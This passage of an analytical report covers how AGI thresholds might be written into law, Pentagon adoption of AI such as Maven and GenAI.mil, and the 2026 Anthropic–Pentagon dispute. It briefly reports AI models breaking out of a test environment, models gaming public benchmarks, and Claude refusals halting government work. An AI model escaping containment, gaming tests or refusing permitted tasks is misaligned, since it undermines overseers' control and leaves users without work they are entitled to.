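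Naam's ratios use extrapolations instead of METR's direct measurements. Real work also includes some tasks that may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, the gap is too large to ignore. METR's number is a good measure of how fast AI is improving at tidy computing tasks, but it can't reliably be used to estimate how much of someone's job AI can do.

### Three ways to write a warning sign

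Suppose Congress wanted companies to notify the Pentagon 30 days before they released certain models. It could write the rule in three ways.

| Trigger | Example | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label AGI | The model is AGI | Could cover dangers that nobody has listed | No agreed test |
| A named capability | The model can break into a defended test network without human help | Directly related to the harm | Misses abilities that are not on the list |
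| Measured task length | The model has a 50% time horizon above 40 hours | Gives a number and shows a trend | Imprecise, and covers mostly computing |

The label "AGI" would fail in policy, and defining it in law would fix only part of the problem. Congress could adopt IBM's definition, for example, but would then need a way to test whether a model can do "any task" that a person can. A company could always avoid the label by finding one more task that its model failed.

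Estimates of task length have errors large enough to matter, even though the measure looks more objective. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was four hours and 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. If the law had set its limit at four hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model was over it. High reliability is also hard to measure. Some jobs are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks of each length.

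A named capability is the best of the three for this purpose because it describes what the government is worried about. The rule would still have to specify how well defended the network is, how often the model has to succeed and how much it may spend on computing. Public tests also become less reliable over time. Dan Tadross of Scale AI told Rounds's subcommittee that most large models in effect cheat on existing benchmarks because they have seen them before. His company sells custom tests, so he had a commercial interest in the point, but David Ferris of Cohere, another AI company, agreed that people could game the public ones. The government would need to keep its tests secret and replace them regularly.

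Vaguely defined capabilities have the same problems as the term "AGI". The Federation of American Scientists suggests thresholds such as automating research, operating alone for long periods, or contributing meaningfully to military decisions. The last threshold is far too loose, since a good search engine would meet it.

OpenAI's milestones are much clearer than "AGI", but the definition of the one it says it has reached doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is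 the source of the 46% figure for tasks lasting only a few hours. The announcement and that figure can both be true if the system sometimes completes the longer tasks. A law with the same wording would let a company decide for itself whether its system met the definition.

Task length would work better as an early warning than as a trigger. The doubling time is the most robust part of METR's data, so Congress could require new hacking and bioweapon tests each time task length doubled, and the exact number of hours would matter little. At the current pace, that would mean testing three or four times a year. Congress could also let officials add a capability to the list when a model did something alarming that nobody had anticipated. That would keep the main advantage of the label AGI without requiring anyone to define it.

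All three rules depend on access to AI developers, because a government that first learned about a model from a press release would be late in applying any of them. Even METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence.

### Words and forecasts

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about words is to give both sides the same definition and see if they still disagree. The disagreement over whether today's best model is AGI is mostly about words, since people who agree on everything the model can do may still define AGI differently.

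Some arguments confuse AGI with superintelligence. The Foreign Affairs essay criticises the pursuit of AGI, then says it is unlikely that "superintelligence is actually imminent". That claim is much easier to defend than the same claim about AGI, because superintelligence is a higher standard. Zweibelson, by contrast, treats any AGI as something far beyond human ability. If they used the terms the same way, they would probably disagree less about AGI, though they would still disagree about how suddenly AI might change war.

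The dispute about adoption is partly about forecasts and partly about budgets. People disagree about whether the first country with a much stronger model would gain a lasting advantage or others would soon catch up, and no definition of AGI or superintelligence can settle that. Even if everyone agreed on the odds, they could still disagree about how much the United States should spend on preparing for the less likely outcome.

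The clearest disagreement about forecasts is between Lifland and colleagues, who study AI timelines, and Naam. Lifland and colleagues use a fairly precise milestone, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They all now think this will probably happen in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Naam thinks such forecasts are badly wrong because AI is improving much more slowly at real work than on benchmarks.

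METR's data aren't yet enough to decide between them. Its January note gave 2030 as the date when the long-run trend would reach a horizon of 167 hours, or about a month of work. A horizon of 27 hours that doubled every 3.6 months would get there around September 2027. But METR warns that most human projects of that length involve working with other people, which none of the tasks in its set required at the time. A model could therefore reach 167 hours on schedule while AI companies still needed most of their researchers.

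## How is the Pentagon bringing AI into the military?

Under its main AI plan, the Pentagon aims to get the best existing models to as many people as possible, quickly. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence. By the standard it sets, 2026 has gone well. About 1.7 million people had used the Pentagon's chatbot service by September, nine months after it opened, and the number using the Maven Smart System doubled while the United States was at war with Iran. It is much harder to tell whether AI has made the military better at its job, because officials mostly publish counts of users and targets.

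### An "AI-first" force

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed a six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, telling every part of the Pentagon to help build an "AI-first" warfighting force. By this he meant that staff should rebuild each procedure the way they would have designed it if today's AI had existed at the time, rather than just add AI to it.

Hegseth took the goal of "dominance" from Executive Order 14179, Trump's January 2025 order on AI, and neither he nor Trump defined it. He wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in using AI militarily, but he didn't name them or explain how he had measured the lead. The Department of War promised "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force" in its press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, and that is no easier to check.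 Hegseth expects the race in military AI to last "for the foreseeable future" and did not say what would end it.

Hegseth requires the Pentagon's central AI office to track how fast projects deploy AI, how many people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding is supposed to depend mainly on usage and effect. Effect is much harder to measure than usage, and Hegseth left the method to the office. Unless the office finds a good one, the money will probably go to the projects with the most users.

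The memo gives the same office, now called the Super Intelligence Office, considerable power over data. Every service had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. The office can order the release of any Pentagon data to people with a security clearance and a valid purpose, within security guidelines. An official who refuses has seven days to justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can take the dispute to the deputy secretary. Hegseth thinks two decades of war have given American forces data that no rival can copy, but that too much of it is in databases that hardly anyone can see.

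A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. For example, it could drop a Pentagon rule that two offices must approve the same software, but not a test required by law. In a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called the team responsible a "SWAT team", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Hegseth listed testing among the possible "blockers", along with contracting and hiring. Dropping a duplicate review might save months at little risk, but a test should delay deployment if it catches a model confusing school buses with troop carriers.

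Hegseth wants troops to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, but the early record was poor. He said in January that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would join the Pentagon's chatbot service that month, but it arrived on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived the same day after months of security testing (Tucker 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The Pentagon may still be able to meet the target, because updating a model from an approved supplier should be quicker than approving a new supplier.

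Hegseth wrote in the memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. The memo applies this equally to a chatbot that fills in travel forms and to AI agents that help plan strikes. The claim is probably true of the chatbot, but it is much less obviously true of the agents, especially since OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July.

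### Seven "pace-setting projects"

Hegseth chose seven projects to show the rest of the department how fast it should move. Each has one leader, who reports progress monthly, and each was supposed to produce a first demonstration by 9 July. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, described the projects' progress to a House subcommittee on 14 May. The table compares the plans with his testimony, *Written Statement for the Record* (2026).

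| Project | What it would do | What Stanley reported in May |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Bring elite units and technology companies together to test new ways of fighting with and against AI | Tests of semi-autonomous swarms |
| Agent Network | Develop AI agents that help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike | Indo-Pacific Command is helping to lead it |
| Ender's Foundry | Simulate combat, to stay ahead of enemies that use AI | Work with DARPA, using data from live exercises |
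| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" | Work on joining military and intelligence data |
| Project Grant | Replace "static" deterrence with "dynamic pressure" | The same data work, with Indo-Pacific Command helping to lead |
| GenAI.mil | Give three million personnel the leading AI models at all classification levels | More than 1.2 million users |
| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work quickly and securely | No separate results |

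Only GenAI.mil was described with figures. Stanley offered to brief the subcommittee on the rest, so its members may know more than the public. The Pentagon does not seem to have published any results from the July demonstrations.

Some of the aims are also hard to interpret. Project Grant seems to use AI to decide how to pressure an adversary and to tell whether the pressure is working, but the public description is too abstract to be sure. Open Arsenal's goal of "hours" might be realistic for new software, such as an update that lets a jammer recognise a new drone, but it can't be for a missile, which still has to be built.

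### How Maven suggests a target

Project Maven began in 2017, when intelligence analysts were spending 16-hour days watching drone video for small signs of a threat. Google was the first big technology partner, but it pulled out in 2018 after protests, and Palantir stepped in, according to Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*. The project has two main parts: computer vision models that recognise objects, and the Maven Smart System, the software that brings everything together on one screen. Suppose a missile launcher is parked beside a road. Roughly, it becomes a target like this:

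1. Drones, satellites, radars and other sensors send data to Maven, which also takes in intelligence reports.
2. Computer vision models, which contractors have trained on vast numbers of aerial images, scan the pictures and flag the launcher as a vehicle of interest.
3. Maven combines this detection with the other data. An analyst might see that the vehicle matches a radar contact, and that it has visited a known missile base twice that week.
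4. Maven presents the launcher as a potential target, with the supporting intelligence.
5. Military staff check that it is a legitimate target, and a commander decides whether to attack.

People make the final decision, but with information that AI has already sorted. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, National Defense University researchers Annett and Giordano (2026) point out that these systems determine which patterns get priority and which options a commander sees. They want military doctrine to spell out where AI can inform or speed up a decision, and to keep responsibility with the commander.

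A 2019 case shows that a human decision to strike guarantees little. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor, Barakat, told NPR that he and two friends were farm labourers on their way home. His friends died and he lost an arm. The military rejected his account, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review. If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle but people misjudged who was in it, an error that better object recognition would not have prevented.

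### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The war with Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Stanley later put the American total at 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Brian Hudson, 2026), an opinion piece critical of the campaign, cites Reuters as saying that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes.

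These figures make it plausible that Maven sped up targeting, but it is unclear by how much, and planners could have prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Stanley told Congress that Maven and a related system, the War Data Platform, had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen from weeks to hours. Both claims could be true if they describe different steps, but he didn't explain what he had timed or how many cases he had looked at.

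Stanley's user figures are just as hard to interpret. He reported a fourfold increase in users and put the total at more than 50,000. But in September another official, James Mazol, said Maven had about 50,000 users in January, before the war, and now had more than 100,000, according to Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. By Mazol's figures, the total had only doubled between January and September, four months after Stanley spoke. Stanley's fourfold increase may refer to users in one region or to people logged in on a given day.

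The worst known failure came on the first day of the war, when a strike on a girls' elementary school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials told several news outlets that American forces were involved. Reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own investigation, so outsiders can't tell how much AI contributed. If old intelligence listed the school as a military site, Maven could have passed that error along faster without adding a new one.

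Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures "can speed up that type of error", he said. He cares most about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. He also said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. The Pentagon could therefore fix part of the problem through purchasing, without any advance in AI.

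Some officials and companies hope that AI will make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. Shabibi looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven's models in December 2017. He found none, and reports that civilian harm increased. But the list of strikes that used Maven is still classified, and harm could have risen for other reasons, such as more strikes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that AI didn't reduce harm than that AI increased it.

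By July the head of US Central Command had told the White House that his forces had mostly run out of designated targets, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces and had effectively blockaded the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, thinks leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". This criticizes the leaders more than Maven, since software for finding targets can't predict whether destroying them will end a war. But it means that a count of 13,000 targets is weak evidence of military success.

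In September, nearly seven months into the war, Stanley acknowledged another weakness. He said the military was "really good" at using AI for tactical jobs, but not at connecting supply data all the way back to the factory. He wanted to know what the Pentagon should be doing now to prepare for a fight lasting 90 or 180 days.

### A permanent place in the budget

In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary, ordered officials to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record is an established program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget plans, so its managers don't have to look for funding every year, though Congress still has to approve the money. Demarest (2022) reported in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says* that an earlier attempt at a transition had run into trouble in Congress. Vincent wrote about Feinberg's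 order in late November but didn't say whether the Pentagon had carried it out.

Maven's new status as a program of record brings permanent funding, which should make it easier to plan around, but it could also bring back the slow procedures that the project was meant to escape. Stanley told Congress that Maven had succeeded by breaking with the old programs of record, which "too often delivered capabilities that were obsolete upon arrival". Its engineers worked alongside troops and kept changing the software to fit the troops' work.

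The software has spread well beyond targeting. A 2024 contract covered thousands of users at five regional and specialised commands (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*). The Marine Corps expanded its licences on 1 October 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). The AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*).

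A single system is easier for troops to learn than ten and lets them share what they see, but it also makes the Pentagon dependent on Palantir. In August, a memo told agencies to find uses for the company's software and directed up to $244 million of work to it without competition. *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that the memo did not include the justifications such awards require. This is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's strategy, which calls for "robust competition" and for systems whose parts other companies can replace.

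The War Data Platform, which supplies much of the data for these tools, is expanding too. In May, Stanley said an older system called Advana would keep supporting the Pentagon's financial audit, leaving the new platform to focus on warfighting and intelligence. By November, major changes to the audit strategy depended on the new platform, according to *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform* (Vincent, 2026). The audit examines the Pentagon's accounts, so passing it would not show whether the Pentagon's AI works.

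### A chatbot for three million people

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025) reports that some employees who got a pop-up invitation suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email from Hegseth then told them that it was real and that he expected everyone to use it. Military personnel, civilian employees and contractors can log in. Since August they have been able to choose between Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and use them with sensitive but unclassified information.

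People mostly use the models for office work, such as writing and summarising documents, doing research, checking code, filling in travel forms and helping with planning and logistics. The site reminds them to double-check the answers. Officials have also used it to write reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Many of these reports probably deserve little more effort. But Congress relies on them to find out what the Pentagon is doing, so a fluent report that nobody has checked could be worse than a late one.

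Mazol said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when Trump's second term began. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* that by September, 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and about 500,000 used it almost every day. Even if these counts are somewhat generous, that is a large increase in less than two years.

The counting does seem generous. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly the same total in early July, which suggests that either growth had stopped or Mazol was using an old number. In the same week as Mazol's remarks, an official said the service had seen more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). A service cannot have more users in a week than it has ever had, so at least one figure must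 be out of date or measure something else, such as visits.

The number of AI agents is also uncertain. In April a senior official said staff had created 100,000 of them. Three weeks later Stanley told Congress that GenAI.mil had deployed more than 60,000. The figures may differ because people created many agents they never used.

Staff use AI partly because Hegseth told them to use it every day. One official told a reporter that team members could not bring work into the office unless they had run it through AI at least once. Another paid for Anthropic's Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. That official complained that GenAI.mil didn't work inside email or let users build agents, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. But in July the Pentagon was training sailors in Hawaii to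 build agents, so access or training may be uneven.

These comments come from only two anonymous people, but they are more informative than the totals, since a log-in shows only that someone opened the tool. To find out whether GenAI.mil saves time, the Pentagon could give similar paperwork to staff with and without it, then compare their speed and error rates. It does not appear to have published any such study. Its office for responsible AI, which might have pushed for one, was badly short of staff early in the year.

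Widespread use of AI in the military could create a shortage of computing power. Stanley said in September that he was worried because neither the Pentagon nor industry had enough capacity: "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me." He wants staff to use smaller models where they will do the job.

### Commercial models on secret networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security work, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). Some of this work is done on classified networks, which are separate from the internet and from the network that carries GenAI.mil. Officials plan to put frontier models on the networks for secret and top-secret information, and into special access programmes, whose existence may be secret.

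The Pentagon relied on Anthropic for its classified AI work until 2026. It then fell out with the company over limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and ordered its staff to stop using Claude. By 10 September, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced" with no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*).

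Sankar's claim is plausible, although his company sells Maven and he would be unlikely to advertise a problem. The computer vision models that find objects in drone video are older than today's chatbots, and Palantir could replace the language model without changing them. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either, but he gave no test results.

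Michael also admitted that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the leading model changes every month. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can switch when one falls behind or withdraws. But it also has to test every new version of every model, which is a large job because it wants each one in use within 30 days.

The military wants models that rarely refuse a request. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", citing records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. One good reason for this is that a bomb disposal team needs to ask about explosives, and a commercial model may treat the question as a threat. But a refusal can also make a tired officer reconsider a bad idea, and a model trained to refuse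 very little will give officers fewer chances to do so.

Classified work makes the shortage of computing power worse, because the Pentagon can't train models on secret data in ordinary commercial data centres. Officials have asked Congress to fund the "AI Arsenal", a network of secure computing centres. It would range from sites using more than 100 megawatts, which could train large models, to portable units that work offline near the front. Stanley told Congress that Iran had attacked commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war, which is a good reason to spread the computers out.

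In his testimony on where to build them, he mistakenly referred to 640 million acres of Pentagon-owned land. The whole federal government owns roughly that much, and the Pentagon's share is a small fraction.

### An early look at new models

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which deals mainly with the danger that AI will help people break into computer systems. It gave Hegseth 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of the Pentagon's systems by taking "appropriate and expeditious action". A committee responsible for national security systems across the government got almost the same instruction. Both instructions are so vague that it would be hard to prove a failure to comply.

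The order's section on new models requires the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, to help create classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing system. The section is much weaker than the mandatory review that Trump rejected in May.

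The threshold is sensible because it depends on a specific ability rather than a label such as AGI. With early access, the people who defend military networks could also learn which weaknesses the model is likely to find, and a new clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the repairs. But a month's warning helps only if they can fix those weaknesses in that time, which may be difficult because the military runs a lot of old software.

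The scheme also has two gaps: developers can decline to take part, and the tests cover only hacking. A model could pass them and still give a commander bad advice about a target. By August, officials were telling companies that the government would also check whether new models could help make biological weapons, which went beyond the order.

Early access to a model under the order doesn't give troops permission to use it in operations, and the order allows conditions on what the government does with the model before release. The NSA might still find problems early that would otherwise delay approval, which could help the Pentagon meet Hegseth's 30-day target.

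### Did moving the AI office slow things down?

In August 2025, Feinberg put the AI office under the research chief. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) predicted that the move would hurt adoption. They argued that it would signal to the military that AI "isn't ready for prime time", and they expected the office's work to get stuck in the ordinary administrative and budget process. Both knew the bureaucracy well, since Michael Horowitz had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon and Radha Plumb had run the AI office, though Plumb might object to a demotion of her old job.

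Their main example was a programme to connect military command centres. The office ran it with engineers and troops working together, and had a basic working version in 18 months. Six months later the military had deployed it worldwide. They thought the office had managed this because it was the equal of the research directorate, not part of it. In their view, AI had often stalled at the stage of promising experiments, and putting it back among the researchers would encourage more such experiments.

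So far the prediction looks mostly wrong. GenAI.mil opened less than four months after the move, Maven's user numbers doubled, and Stanley says his office can now award some contracts in as little as 45 days, down from years. Nobody can know what would have happened without the move, and the war and Hegseth's enthusiasm probably mattered more than the office's place in the organisation. Hegseth's strategy also restored some of the office's lost influence, through monthly reports to Feinberg and power over other people's data.

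Plumb and Horowitz were more persuasive about safety. They argued that the Pentagon could adopt AI both quickly and responsibly, and that human oversight and clear accountability had helped it guard against catastrophic risks. Five months later, Hegseth told the department to accept imperfect alignment for the sake of speed.

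## Who sets the limits on military use of AI?

The Pentagon sets most of the limits, within the law of armed conflict. Congress asks for reports on autonomous weapons but bans very little. An AI company's main power is to refuse to sell. In 2026 Anthropic tried to keep its military contracts' limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and in September a federal appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's AI from its systems.

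### The existing rules on autonomous weapons

The law of armed conflict applies to all weapons, including those that use AI. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. These duties fall on people, so a commander who sends an autonomous drone into a town must judge beforehand whether it can tell soldiers from civilians, and can't blame the software afterwards. But the law does not ban autonomous weapons as a class or require a person to approve each shot.

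The Pentagon adds its own review through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human help. Designers must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding. Some supervised defensive weapons, such as guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship, are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

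The word "appropriate" can be interpreted broadly. The United States told other governments in 2018 that human judgment did not have to mean manual control of a weapon, and that the appropriate level of judgment would depend on the circumstances. An officer who had studied a weapon's test results and launched it at tanks in an empty desert might meet the standard without choosing any particular tank. American policy therefore doesn't require a "human in the loop" for every attack, although people often say it does.

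A defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, which has mainly required the Pentagon to keep it informed. The fiscal 2024 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, the fiscal 2025 act requires annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the fiscal 2026 act requires notice of waivers. Congress was somewhat firmer about nuclear weapons in the fiscal 2025 act, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions.

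### What "responsible AI" now means

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" meant taking deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias. "Governable" meant, among other things, that people could switch off a system that misbehaved. The 2023 directive applies these principles to AI in weapons.

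Hegseth replaced them with a much shorter definition in his January 2026 speech at SpaceX. "Gone are the days of equitable AI," he said, according to Lopez. Responsible AI now means "objectively truthful" AI that the department uses securely and within the law. He added that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

The new definition doesn't explicitly require that people be able to trace how a system works, rely on it or turn it off. Hegseth treated equity as a matter of social ideology, but bias can also be a technical fault. A model trained mostly on images of one country's trucks may misclassify another country's as missile launchers. His demand for truthfulness might cover that error, though "truthfulness" is an odd term for it.

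His written strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days (by 8 July). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) points out that the strategy did not rescind the Pentagon's earlier policy on human control, and that commanders might now interpret that policy in different ways. This worry is reasonable, because Directive 3000.09 refers weapons developers to principles that the secretary has partly disowned.

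### Anthropic's two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that were mostly uncontested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 gave it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

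Anthropic let military customers use Claude for purposes it forbade to the public, including offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Officials later said the company had first presented 25 pages of restrictions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

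Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for objecting to AI's use in surveillance and in autonomous warfare. He told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. For example, an agency might lawfully hold huge amounts of data about Americans but lack the staff to piece together everyone's movements, and AI could do that work. His objection to autonomous warfare was that Claude could not yet do it reliably, which leaves open whether a later model could. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

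The Pentagon maintained that elected officials and the military decide how to use a lawful weapon. Hegseth noted that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, he had a good point, because the military shouldn't have to call a supplier during a missile attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage limits.

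The two sides also fell out after an Anthropic executive asked one of the Pentagon's software suppliers about Claude's use in a particular military operation. The court record does not show whether the executive was worried about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, but Michael still cited the episode as a reason for distrust.

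### The break in February

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei at the Pentagon. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the department could not do without it.

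Amodei publicly refused on 26 February to give the Pentagon the access it wanted, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" do so. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but said that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values.

The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. He said he would never let a "woke company" dictate how the military fights. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to defence. The war with Iran began the following day.

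Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said they were "very close". Michael probably thought the threat was mainly about the contract terms, since he still wanted a contract with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Both let the Pentagon exclude suppliers that pose a supply-chain risk, but they define that risk differently.

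| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Possible source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Latest ruling | For Anthropic on almost every claim, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of the motive | Retaliation for criticising the government | Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term |

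Lin found the Pentagon's evidence "slim". It rested entirely on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a war. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining question was whether the Pentagon could trust the company. Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had risen, and Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech.

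In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas considered the risk to the government as a user of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and these refusals had stopped government users more than once. After the disagreement about the overseas operation, the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would work when it was needed. Lin had examined a refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and thought it proved little. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

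Katsas also found that Anthropic's speech had not caused the exclusion. As quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he noted that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon kept working with it until the talks broke down. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

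Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's refusal started the dispute, but weaker evidence for why the government then went so far. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier, but not why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from buying Claude for their own unrelated business. Lin's explanation fits that attempted ban better.

The appeals court's argument about risk could also apply to companies other than Anthropic, because their frontier models are unpredictable too. At the May hearing, Katsas worried that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, writes that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, and that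 the wording Congress chose indicates a different kind of threat.

In practice, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, including subcontracts that use Claude for Pentagon work. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, but went against the order to every federal agency and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

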